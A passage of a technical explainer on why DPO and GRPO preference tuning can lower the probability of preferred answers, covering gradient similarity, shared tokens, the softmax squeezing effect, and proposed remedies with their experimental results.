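Suppose $\|g_+\|^2 = 4$, $\|g_-\|^2 = 16$ and the inner product is 6. The preferred log-probability changes by $C(4-6) = -2C$ and the dispreferred one by $C(6-16) = -10C$. The gap between them grows by $8C$, so the loss falls even though both responses become less likely. In general, the gap grows by $C\|g_+ - g_-\|^2$, which is never negative, so there are three possible outcomes: both log-probabilities rise, both fall, or the preferred one rises and the dispreferred one falls.

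| Condition on the inner product | Preferred | Dispreferred | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than both squared lengths | rises | falls | Lengths squared 4 and 16, inner product 1: $+3C$ and $-15C$ |
| Between the two, with $\|g_-\|^2$ the larger | falls | falls further | 4 and 16, inner product 6: $-2C$ and $-10C$ |
| Between the two, with $\|g_+\|^2$ the larger | rises further | rises | 16 and 4, inner product 6: $+10C$ and $+2C$ |

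The preferred response becomes less likely only if the cosine of the angle between the two gradients exceeds $\|g_+\|/\|g_-\|$, so the gradients must be similar and the dispreferred one must also be longer. In the example, the cosine is 0.75 and the ratio is 0.5. Yuan and colleagues found that the dispreferred gradient was often the longer one. A likely reason is that a token's gradient shrinks as its probability approaches 1, and SFT on the preferred responses has already made their tokens more probable.

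They also trained models on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. The log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred summaries rose and fell together from step to step, and under DPO both drifted downwards. In another run, both drifted upwards. An upward drift is a problem when the dispreferred answer is dangerous, because the loss can improve while that answer becomes more likely.

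The example also shows that the fall is avoidable. If we divide each gradient by its own length before the subtraction, the changes become $+0.5C$ and $-C$, so the preferred response becomes more likely and the dispreferred one less likely. Yuan and colleagues propose this as a modification of DPO, and it works to first order unless the gradients point in exactly the same direction. So DPO makes the preferred response less likely because of how it weights the two gradients, even when a better update direction is available. The same analysis covers many relatives of DPO, which weight the gradients differently, and *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) adopts the general form.

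### Answers that share most of their words

The earliest version of this explanation concerned similarity in the text of the two responses. *Smaug* (Pal et al., 2024) reported that DPO lowers the probability of preferred responses when the responses in each pair have a small edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. Two solutions to a maths problem that differ in a single digit have an edit distance of about 1.

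Yuan and colleagues worked out what happens at each token when two responses of equal length differ at one position, such as "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the same sentence with "negative". Before the differing word, the tokens and their contexts are identical, so the upward and downward pushes on their probabilities cancel. At the differing word, the context is still the same, and the preferred token becomes more likely. The problem starts with the tokens after that word, which are the same in both responses but have slightly different contexts.

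Suppose the model gives the next shared token a probability of 0.9 after "positive" and 0.6 after "negative", and only one other token is possible. The gradient is larger when the token's probability is lower, so the push down from the dispreferred response is four times as strong as the push up from the preferred one. If both pushes act on the same adjustable scores, the token's log-probability in the preferred response falls by about $0.06C$. At the differing word, if "positive" has a probability of 0.5 and "negative" 0.4, the log-probability of "positive" rises by $0.9C$. Fifteen shared tokens like this would cancel that gain, and more than fifteen would make the whole preferred response less likely.

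This calculation assumes, as Pal and colleagues do, that the shared text is more likely after the preferred word than after the dispreferred one. That is reasonable after SFT on the preferred responses, but it may not hold for every pair.

To test the prediction, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", the preferred answer became more likely. When they added the word "sentiment" to both answers, the preferred answer became less likely, and its probability fell further with the longer ending "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the shared words were almost identical.

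The results fit the formula's general pattern but not its exact threshold. With the shared endings, the preferred response's probability fell even though the inner product stayed below the level at which the formula predicts a fall. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation is too loose. It offers a reason why the fall grows with the shared ending, but it does not reliably predict whether a particular response's probability will fall.

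If the words two answers share make the preferred answer less likely, training could protect those words. *GAW-PO* (2026) protects tokens in the dispreferred response whose gradients align with the gradient of the paired preferred response, or with the average gradient over all preferred responses. Replacing the single average with four groups of preferred responses raised the mean benchmark score only from 47.82 to 47.94, and using two groups lowered it, so describing the preferred gradients in finer detail seems to add little.

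### How probability can move to the opposite answer

Shared words can't explain the one-token experiments, because "No" and "Never" have no shared ending. Razin and colleagues looked instead at the hidden embedding $h$ and the tokens' output vectors, which are the rows of the model's final matrix. A token's score is the inner product of $h$ and that token's output vector.

If training changes only the output vectors, the preferred token can't lose probability. Razin and colleagues prove that its log-probability then changes in proportion to

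$$\big(1 - \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) + \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big)\,\|h\|^2$$

which is never negative. This is the same result as in the three-outcome example, where each outcome had its own adjustable number. Yuan and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a model that spreads its probability evenly over several tokens. For a single pair of one-token answers, any fall must therefore involve a change in the hidden embedding.

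DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's output vector minus the dispreferred token's. This can make the preferred token less likely, as in a model with three tokens and two dimensions. The preferred token is "No", the dispreferred token is "Never", and the hidden embedding starts at $(-1.5, 4)$.

| Token | Output vector | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
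|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 1) | 2.5 | 0.63 | 1.5 | 0.26 |
| Never | (2, 1) | 1.0 | 0.14 | −1.0 | 0.02 |
| Yes | (−1, 0) | 1.5 | 0.23 | 2.5 | 0.72 |

The output vector of "No" minus that of "Never" is $(-1, 0)$, so a step of one unit in that direction moves the hidden embedding to $(-2.5, 4)$. The score of "No" drops by 1 and that of "Never" by 2, so the gap between them widens, which lowers the loss. But $(-1, 0)$ is also the output vector of "Yes", so the score of "Yes" rises by 1 and it becomes the most likely answer.

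The output vectors of real models tend to encode meaning as directions. "No" and "Never" both express disagreement, so subtracting one vector from the other removes much of what they have in common. The difference can point almost anywhere, including towards agreement. Razin and colleagues split this difference into a part along the preferred token's vector and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles was larger for every model and pair in the one-token experiments.

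The toy model holds the output vectors fixed, which makes it much easier for the log-probability of "No" to fall. If the output vectors were also updated, at the same learning rate, they would raise that log-probability at a rate of about 9.3, while the hidden embedding would lower it at a rate of only 0.3. In a real network, though, the hidden embedding depends on every layer below it and could move much further in one step. The theory identifies one effect that lowers the preferred answer's probability, but whether that probability falls overall also depends on other effects.

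### What happened in the one-token experiments

The experiments used 1,000 prompts about whether the ends justify the means. During SFT, Razin and colleagues randomly labeled statements that endorsed this view "No", "Never", "Maybe" or "Perhaps", and gave the others a random label such as "Yes" or "Sure". They then ran DPO for 100 steps with $\beta = 0.1$ and discarded runs in which the loss ever rose, leaving five to ten runs per setting.

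| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Largest fall during training | Net change after 100 steps | Gainers with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | +0.18 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | little or no gain | three forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | +0.71 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | +0.84 | "yes", "Yeah" |
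| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | little or no gain | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | +0.86 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The preferred token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. Each figure is the largest drop between any two steps of a run, and training had often raised the probability before it fell. On OLMo-1B, the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.87 in the first five steps and then fell most of the way back. In four of the six settings, the preferred token was still more probable after 100 steps than at the start (for "Sure", in at least four of the five runs). The falls in those four settings count as likelihood displacement only if measured from the peak.

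The most alarming result, a shift towards "Yes", also faded. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen in all eight runs by step 5, by 0.40 on average. By step 25, "no" with a space in front had gained the most, at 0.90. By step 100, that token and "No" with a space in front had gained 0.84 between them, so the model was again favouring a negative answer, but through different tokens. The evidence from Llama-3-8B is weaker, because "No", "Never" and "Maybe" were each among the three biggest gainers in only one of the five runs.

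A drop in probability could reverse completely. In a version of Llama-3-8B without SFT, the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.99 to nearly zero while "certain" took its place. By step 100, "Sure" had returned to near 0.99.

The early phase is still relevant because ordinary preference tuning passes over each pair only a few times, so a model could finish training while the probability of "Yes" is rising quickly. But the experiments are better evidence that displacement can happen briefly in a simple setting than that it persists.

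Similar meanings seem to affect where the lost probability goes more than how much the preferred answer loses. Whenever a token with a different meaning from the preferred answer gained probability, the two answers in the pair meant much the same thing. The size of the drop in the preferred answer's probability followed no such pattern, and the largest drop came from training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", which are opposites. This is compatible with the theory, which concerns the inner product of output vectors, because two tokens with opposite meanings can still have similar vectors.

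### A similarity score that predicts the fall

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score from the hidden embeddings at every position. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the output matrix combines the hidden embedding at that position with the prediction error (the difference between the actual token and the predicted probabilities). The inner product of two such gradients is therefore the inner product of their hidden embeddings times a weight that depends on the errors. The weights lie between −2 and 2, and on average more than 69% of them were positive in the models and datasets the paper examined.

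Setting every weight to one gives the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. Let $H_+$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and $H_-$ the same sum for the dispreferred response. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y^+, y^-) = H_+ \cdot H_- - \|H_+\|^2$$

The score has the same form as the one-step change in the preferred response's likelihood, except that the sign is reversed and sums of hidden embeddings replace the gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in that likelihood. Computing the score takes one pass of the data through the model and no training.

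Nearly a third of the weights were negative, so setting them all to 1 is crude, and the case for the score depends on how well it predicts. Razin and colleagues took 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers scored by a language model, and ranked them by CHES. They selected 512 pairs around each of five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest, and trained a separate copy of the model on each group for one epoch. They repeated this three times and measured the average change in the preferred answers' log-probability.

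In every model tested, the higher a group's CHES score, the more probability its preferred responses lost. In the lowest-scoring group, the preferred responses gained probability. The results were similar on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of human preferences.

When the researchers ranked the same data by edit distance, adjusted for length, the preferred responses became more likely in almost every group, and the few falls were small. Ranking by the inner product of the two final hidden embeddings did no better. This is good evidence against Pal and colleagues' explanation for ordinary chat data, but it doesn't refute their result for near-copies, which the sentiment experiment by Yuan and colleagues supports. Most pairs in UltraFeedback were written separately, so there are few near-copies for edit distance to detect. Two answers with few words in common can still have similar embeddings.

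A weakness of the CHES score is that it also depends on response length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive, so a longer dispreferred response adds more positive terms and raises the score. High-scoring pairs did tend to have longer dispreferred responses, and low-scoring pairs longer preferred ones. A longer response also tends to have a larger gradient, which by the one-step formula makes a fall more likely even if the two responses are no more alike. The test did not include the difference in length as a rival predictor, so it's unclear how much of the score's success comes from similarity. Razin and colleagues did use a length-adjusted version to filter the training data for an experiment on refusals.

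The theory behind the score also simplifies the network by treating the hidden embedding of every possible context as a free parameter that training can change independently. In a real model, the same layers compute all the embeddings, so changing one changes many others. The CHES test used ordinary models, which suggests that the ranking holds despite this simplification, but the test trained on each group for only 16 updates of 32 pairs each.

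Similarity between pairs also matters. Razin and colleagues show that other examples can make a preferred response less likely, most obviously when the same response is dispreferred elsewhere in the data. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a related effect between responses that are similar but not identical. A single training step on one pair made the preferred response and others with a similar meaning more likely, and barely affected unrelated ones. With many pairs, updates from one pair affected related responses in others, which the paper suggests may cause displacement. An answer could then lose probability because it resembles a dispreferred answer to a different prompt, even if the two answers in its own pair are nothing alike.

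### Pairs that are close to a tie

Recent work often links displacement to pairs in which the preferred answer is only slightly better. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, report that about half the pairs in UltraFeedback have ratings less than one point apart. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each of three groups of 5,000 pairs, sorted by the difference in rating. The smaller the difference, the worse the model performed on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model compares chatbots' answers.

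They offer displacement as the likely reason, but a difference in rating is a poor measure of similarity. Two good poems on different subjects can have equal ratings, and two calculations that differ by one digit can have very different ones. Pairs with nearly equal ratings are also more likely to be mislabeled, which could harm training by itself. The training measurements for the three groups were the loss, the margins and the share of pairs ordered correctly. These all depend on the difference between the two responses, so they can't show whether the preferred responses became less likely.

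Pang and colleagues argue that near-ties are still useful if the training method suits them. Their method, MixDPO, applies DPO to the clearer pairs and then runs SFT on the preferred answers from the 7,387 closest pairs. Compared with plain DPO, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 16.8% to 36.7%, and the win rate adjusted for answer length from 9.4% to 14.4%. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark, the same model did worse than plain DPO. When they moved 30,653 pairs from DPO to SFT, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell to 2.6%. Near-ties can evidently help, but the results depend too much on the cut-off between clear and close pairs to support much of a conclusion about displacement.

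Another approach is to stop treating every label as correct. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compares each pair's margin during training with a running average over recent batches. A margin well above the average suggests that the label is right, one well below suggests that it is reversed, and one near the average suggests that the answers are close to a tie. The loss combines ordinary DPO, DPO with the answers swapped and a term that discourages a large margin in either direction. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, the method won 60.5% of comparisons with plain DPO on average, against 55.5% for the next-best method. The term for ties should weaken the drag in near-identical pairs, because it stops training from forcing the two answers apart, but we can't tell from win rates alone whether this is why the method works.

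Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, address the fall in the preferred response's likelihood more directly. They call a pair noisy if the reference model gives its two responses similar likelihoods, and they keep noisy pairs in training without applying the DPO loss to them. For these pairs, their method, ComPO, first presented in 2025, makes small random changes to the model and checks whether each change makes the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely. This is called zeroth-order because it doesn't compute a gradient.

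This yes-or-no test is a comparison oracle. Suppose that $f$ is an unknown measure of how badly aligned the model is, and $z_i$ is a random change scaled by a small number $r$. The oracle's answer $y_i$ is −1 if the change is an improvement and +1 otherwise, so that

$$y_i \approx \mathrm{sign}\big(f(\theta + r z_i) - f(\theta)\big) \approx \mathrm{sign}\big(z_i \cdot \nabla f(\theta)\big)$$

Each answer gives one bit of information about the direction of the gradient. ComPO finds the direction that best agrees with many of these answers, assuming that only a small share of the parameters matter much. It then moves the model in the opposite direction to reduce $f$.

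The oracle's test is stricter than DPO's, because a change that makes both responses less likely fails it, however much the gap between them grows. In the example, the DPO direction, with changes of $-2C$ and $-10C$, would fail, and the direction with changes of $+0.5C$ and $-C$ would pass. Chen and colleagues report that their method outperforms existing ones on benchmarks across several model families, and that likelihood changes within pairs are consistent with less displacement. To keep the search manageable, the practical version changes only the output layer. Some of the benefit may therefore come from keeping the hidden embeddings fixed, since training on a single pair of one-token answers then can't make the preferred answer less likely.

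## The third explanation: pushing down unlikely answers

During DPO, answers outside the preference pair can also lose probability. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked many kinds of response to 500 of the prompts, including ChatGPT's rephrasings of both answers, answers to other prompts, unrelated English sentences and random strings of words. All of them became less likely. Resemblance to the dispreferred answer might explain why the rephrasings did, but it can hardly explain why the random strings did.

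Ren and Sutherland traced these drops in probability to the softmax function. They called the cause the squeezing effect because the lost probability is squeezed into the most likely output.

### The softmax step by hand

Their proof covers a classifier with fixed features, in which training changes only the output matrix. Let $z$ be the list of token scores, $p$ the probabilities that softmax computes from them, and $e_y$ a list with 1 in the position of token $y$ and 0 elsewhere. A downward push on $y$ with step size $s$ changes the scores to

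$$z_{\mathrm{new}} = z + s\,(p - e_y)$$

The score of $y$ falls. Every other token's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so the score of the most likely of these tokens rises the most.

This example has four tokens with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. The second is the preferred answer and the fourth is the dispreferred one. The table shows the effect of a step of size 1, first with the downward push alone and then with both halves of the DPO update.

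| | Top | Preferred | Third | Dispreferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Change in score, downward push alone | +0.70 | +0.20 | +0.09 | −0.99 |
| Probability after | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| Change in score, full DPO step | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Probability after | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.003 |

The downward push alone lowers the dispreferred token's probability by only 0.008, because that probability was already close to zero. The top token gains 0.10, most of it from the preferred token. The preferred token loses probability even though its score rises, because the top token's score rises more and softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

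For a small step, the log-probability of any token $i$ other than $y$ changes by about

$$s\,\Big(p_i + p_y - \sum_j p_j^2\Big)$$

The sum of squares measures how concentrated the distribution is. It is close to 1 when one token has nearly all the probability and close to 0 when many tokens share it. A token loses probability when $p_i + p_y$ is less than this sum. In the example, the sum is 0.54 and the preferred and dispreferred tokens together have a probability of 0.21, so the preferred token loses probability.

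The formula agrees with Ren and Sutherland's findings. They proved that the most likely token other than $y$ always gains probability. They also noted that more tokens tend to lose probability when the distribution is more sharply peaked and when $y$ is less likely to begin with. If the distribution is flat, every other token gains equally.

### The upward push can cancel the squeeze

DPO also pushes the preferred token up, which adds $s\,(e_{y^+} - p)$ to the scores. If both tokens follow the same context, the two $p$ terms cancel. The preferred token must then gain probability, as in the earlier three-outcome example, and in the table it rises from 0.20 to 0.41. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this limit of the explanation.

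Squeezing therefore can't explain displacement by itself. The preferred answer can become less likely only if the two tokens' scores depend on shared weights, as in the experiments by Razin and colleagues, or if the two answers have different contexts after their first few tokens.

Long answers meet both conditions. Once the two answers differ, their later tokens have different contexts, so the upward and downward pushes no longer act on the same distribution. Nothing cancels the squeeze in the dispreferred answer's contexts, and the squeeze can then affect the preferred answer through the shared weights.

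Ren and Sutherland describe this transfer with a product of three terms:

$$\Delta \log \pi \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}\, \mathcal{K}\, \mathcal{G}$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the gap between the predicted probabilities and the training target, which sets the size and direction of the push. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how strongly training in one context changes the scores in another, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability. DPO has one product of these three terms for each answer, and the two products enter with opposite signs.

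Suppose SFT has already raised the preferred answer's next token to a probability of 0.90, leaving 0.09 for a rival token and 0.01 for a third. In the dispreferred answer's context, the same three tokens have probabilities of 0.05, 0.94 and 0.01. DPO pushes the preferred token up in the first context and the third token down in the second. If the downward push carries over to the preferred context at half strength, the combined changes to the scores there are +0.125, +0.38 and −0.505. The preferred token falls from 0.90 to 0.88, and the rival rises from 0.09 to 0.11. The upward push was weak because the preferred token was already likely, while the downward push was close to its maximum because the third token was so unlikely.

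If less than about a quarter of the push carried over, the preferred token would rise instead. So the squeezing explanation depends on how much of the push carries over in real models. Ren and Sutherland left the interaction between the two pushes to future work.

### Evidence from language models

If probability is moving to the top outputs, the log-probability of the model's top-ranked tokens should rise. Ren and Sutherland summed the log-probability of the top-ranked token at each position in the preferred answer. The total rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs of DPO. The log-probability of the preferred answers had risen less during SFT, from −130 to −90.

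This is good evidence that DPO sharpens the model's predictions. However, the measurement follows the text of the preferred answer, not text the model wrote, so it doesn't show which complete answers became more likely. The most likely tokens may not form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this sharpening could be why some models start repeating phrases after preference tuning.

The other responses moved roughly as the theory predicts. The preferred answer lost probability more slowly than its rephrasings, and the dispreferred answer lost probability faster than its rephrasings. So the upward push slowed the preferred answer's decline but was too weak to stop it. In several models, the preferred answer became more likely at first and less likely only later.

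Ren and Sutherland also varied the amount of SFT before DPO, using none, one epoch or ten epochs. Probabilities fell faster after longer SFT. Squeezing would produce this, because SFT makes the distribution more peaked and leaves the dispreferred answer further from the peak. But the experiment doesn't distinguish squeezing from the explanation given by Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, who expected a decline because SFT gives the preferred answers an artificially high starting probability.

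### Why the source of the dispreferred answer matters

The size of the downward push on a token's score is $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the token's probability. The push is 0.99 for a token with a probability of 0.01, but only 0.30 for one with a probability of 0.70. DPO therefore pushes hardest on the tokens that the model was already least likely to produce. Answers written by people or other models often contain many of these unlikely tokens.

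On-policy answers are mostly ones to which the model already gives high probability. If the dispreferred token in the example had been the top one, a downward push of the same size would have left it at 0.60 and the other three at 0.28, 0.11 and 0.01. Every other token, including the preferred one, would have gained probability. Sampling also limits how often training pushes down unlikely answers, since an answer with a probability of 0.01 turns up about once in a hundred samples.

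Ren and Sutherland found the same contrast in a simulated classifier with 50 classes. Pushing down a class with a probability of about $10^{-5}$ sharply raised the probability of the top class and lowered the probabilities of three others that had been fairly likely. When they pushed down the top class instead, those three became more likely. The squeeze was stronger with 1,000 classes, and language models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens.

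DPO's gradient shrinks as the margin grows, but Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* that it shrinks too slowly. When the model already gives the preferred answer an 80% chance of winning, the update still has 20% of its full strength, and at 99% it still has 1%, so it keeps pushing down an answer that is already unlikely. When they trained a 72-billion-parameter model that describes images, plain DPO did worse than SFT on several measures. On NoCaps, a captioning benchmark, DPO scored 118.9 and SFT scored 120.4, but on Flickr30k DPO did better, with 86.5 to SFT's 83.2.

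Their alternative uses mostly on-policy dispreferred answers and weakens the downward push on those with a low average token probability. It beat both methods on every benchmark in the main comparison. This fits the squeezing account, but benchmark scores don't measure which outputs gained probability.

### Raising the dispreferred answer first

Ren and Sutherland tested their explanation with a procedure they call "extend". Before DPO, they ran SFT on both answers in each pair instead of only the preferred one. This makes the rejected answers more likely, so DPO no longer pushes down answers whose probability is already near zero.

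The formula above shows why this might work. Suppose SFT had left the four tokens with probabilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.35, with the dispreferred token last. The sum of squares is now 0.33, and the preferred and dispreferred tokens together have 0.55. A downward push of size 1 would raise the preferred token from 0.20 to 0.23.

The experiment used Qwen1.5-1.8B and 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. One copy of the model had two epochs of ordinary SFT, and the other had two epochs of the extended version. Both then had the same DPO training. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku compared the two copies' answers to 1,000 test prompts.

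| Epochs of DPO | "Extend" win rate, GPT-3.5-Turbo | "Extend" win rate, Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO, the extended model was slightly worse, as expected after training on rejected answers. After DPO, it was better at every stage, although a 51.5% win rate is too close to a tie to mean much with 1,000 comparisons. The probabilities also changed in the predicted way. Other responses fell more slowly than in the ordinary run, and the log-probability of the top-ranked tokens dropped at the start of DPO and ended lower.

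This is the most direct test of the squeezing account, because the DPO stage was the same in both runs. But the extended SFT stage also contained twice as many examples and gave DPO a different reference model, and either difference could have contributed to the result. The judges skipped answers that had degenerated into nonsense, which were less common under "extend", so the win rates may understate its advantage.

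### A rule based on win rates

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* gives a different rule for when DPO raises or lowers a response. A response's true win rate is the chance that it beats the responses it meets in the data. Its model-implied win rate is the same chance as predicted by the current policy, the average of $\sigma(r_\theta(y) - r_\theta(y'))$ over the same opponents $y'$, where $r_\theta$ is the implicit reward. According to the paper's theorem, a small gradient step raises the response if its true win rate is above the implied one and lowers it if below. The change is proportional to the gap between the two rates and to how often the response appears in the data.

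Suppose a response wins 60% of its comparisons, but the policy implies a 75% win rate. DPO then makes the response less likely, which is a useful correction.

When each prompt has only one pair, the preferred response has a recorded win rate of 100%, while the implied win rate is always below 100%. The theorem therefore predicts that every preferred response becomes more likely at every step. When the paper's experiment used many pairs, many of the preferred responses became less likely.

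The reason is that the theorem has no term for the effect of one response on another, so it implies that a response outside the data keeps its probability. That was not true even in the three-outcome example. The theorem is a good guide to what the labels imply, but it leaves out the squeeze and the shared weights, which could make training produce a different result.

The paper also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a version of UltraFeedback in which the preferred answers were replaced with the best of the model's own samples, as scored by a reward model. This model beat one trained on the original data in 52.7% of comparisons, and a second round of sampling and training raised this to 58.6%. These gains are consistent with a benefit from on-policy data. However, only the preferred answers changed, and squeezing depends mainly on how likely the dispreferred answers are, so the gains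 could simply come from better answers to learn from.

### Curvature and sharpness-aware minimisation

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory from the top token to the whole distribution by studying the gap $p - e_y$ between the predictions and the label. Ordinary training shrinks this gap, and a downward push enlarges it. In both cases the gap changes fastest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply.

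Write $e$ for the size of the gap in one such direction and $\lambda$ for the curvature there. One step changes it to approximately

$$e_{\mathrm{new}} = \big(1 - \eta\mu\,(\lambda + \rho\lambda^2)\big)\,e$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which is negative for a downward push, and $\mu$ is the squared length of the feature vector. Ordinary gradient descent has $\rho = 0$.

In the four-token example, the direction of highest curvature has $\lambda$ of about 0.33 and is close to a straight trade between the top token and the preferred one. With $\eta\mu = -1$, one step widens the gap in that direction by 33%, which raises the top token and lowers the preferred one. In a direction with a curvature of 0.05, the gap would grow by only 5%.

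The extra term in $\rho$ comes from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an existing method for finding solutions where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. At each step, SAM temporarily moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. If $\rho$ has the same sign as the learning rate, the extra term slows the harmful growth, mainly where squeezing is strongest. With $\rho = -0.5$, growth in the first direction falls from 33% to about 28%, while growth in the second stays at about 5%.

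Full SAM almost doubles the training time, so Luo and colleagues applied the temporary move only to the output layer. This version, logits-SAM, added 2% to 3% to the training time of Pythia-2.8B. In runs with GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, SAM made the preferred answers more likely, made the likelihood of the dispreferred answers fall more slowly, and kept the model's most likely responses from becoming even more likely.

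Answer quality also improved. Pythia-2.8B's win rate against the human-preferred answers, as judged by GPT-5-mini, rose from 56.4% to 60.5% on HH-RLHF and from 34.8% to 36.6% on TL;DR. Mistral-7B's Arena-Hard score rose from 19.0% to 23.1%. But the method is sensitive to the size of the temporary move. Luo and colleagues tried four sizes with Pythia, and only one beat plain DPO on all four comparisons in that test.

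Like the original squeezing proof, their theory also holds the features fixed and treats the upward and downward pushes separately, so it doesn't show when the downward push outweighs the upward one. The measured probabilities are stronger evidence for the remedy than the theory is.

Luo and colleagues also trained Gemma-2B-IT to refuse harmful requests, using answers sampled from the model itself. Plain DPO lowered its refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 77.0%, while logits-SAM raised it to 81.4%. On test prompts, the rate was 72.3% before training, 70.8% after plain DPO and 75.4% after logits-SAM. The test rates would fit a set of 65 prompts, which would mean the model refused only one fewer prompt after plain DPO. Filtering the data by CHES score raised the test rate to 78.5%, and combining the filter with logits-SAM raised it to 87.7%. On-policy data evidently didn't guarantee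 an improvement, but plain DPO did little damage.

### Does reinforcement learning escape it?

Reinforcement learning samples new answers as the model changes, so it should mostly avoid pushing down answers that are already very unlikely. But it still pushes bad answers down. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning models, the model writes several answers to a question and a program scores them. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

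If a fraction $q$ of the answers is correct, each correct answer gets a weight of $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ and each incorrect one gets $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$. Training therefore pushes down each mistake more strongly when mistakes are rarer. With six correct answers out of eight, the weights are +0.58 and −1.73.

In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how a single GRPO update changes the likelihood of correct answers. For each maths question, they reset the model, sampled eight answers, made one update and recorded the average change in the correct answers' log-probability. With DeepSeek-1.5B, correct answers became less likely for a significant share of the questions. Two Qwen models mostly showed gains, though many were small. The researchers call this pattern "lazy likelihood displacement", a broader term than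 likelihood displacement because it includes very small gains.

Without the downward push, most correct answers gained much more likelihood. The questions with the smallest gains under GRPO tended to have incorrect answers that were almost right, such as a sound solution in the wrong format. This looks more like the second explanation than the third, because the incorrect answers shared many steps with the correct ones and were not especially unlikely, since the model itself had generated them.

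Removing the downward push entirely cut the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five maths benchmarks from 41.1% to 39.8%. On some questions, the correct answers also gained less probability without it. One possible reason is that squeezing helps when the model's most likely answer is correct, since that answer receives the probability that other answers lose.

The downward push may help plain DPO as well. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) examined DPO's upward and downward pushes separately and found that, later in training, the downward push influenced results outside the training distribution. The paper suggests that this may partly explain why DPO generalises better than SFT. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), attributes the squeezing effect to improperly applied downward pushes.

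A more selective approach weakens the push only on tokens in an incorrect answer that would otherwise make correct answers less likely. Deng, Ren and colleagues identified these tokens from the hidden embeddings and the prediction errors. In one-update tests, correct answers then gained more likelihood than under plain GRPO, and more than when the researchers did the same to an equal number of random tokens. Average benchmark scores rose by 0.8 to 2.4 points across five training runs. The largest gain came almost entirely from the small AMC benchmark, where the score rose from 35.0% to 47.5%, while two of the other four scores fell.

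Displacement did far more damage when the model could use a search engine. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained four Qwen2.5 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. At first, rewards rose while the likelihood of correct responses stayed flat. In the run they describe in most detail, the likelihood declined slowly from about step 60, though rewards kept rising. After about step 120 it dropped sharply, the gradients became very large and training collapsed. All four models collapsed within 300 steps.

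Squeezing should make the model's predictions sharper, but in this case of displacement they became more spread out, until the model produced random tokens. The researchers point to two other causes. Many incorrect responses began with a good search query, and by step 140 about 60% of them had retrieved the same documents as a correct response. Penalising the whole response therefore also penalised the good query. The search results were also unfamiliar text, which lowered the likelihood of whatever the model wrote next.

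To stop the decline, the researchers added a penalty that applies when an update lowers the total likelihood of an action, such as a search query, in a response that scored at least the group average. The penalty covers only the tokens that became less likely. A weak version delayed the collapse of one 3-billion-parameter model from about step 200 to step 220, while a version 20 times as strong prevented it. With the penalty, the 7-billion-parameter base model got 48.0% of answers exactly correct, compared with 35.0% for the best version of the GRPO model before its collapse.

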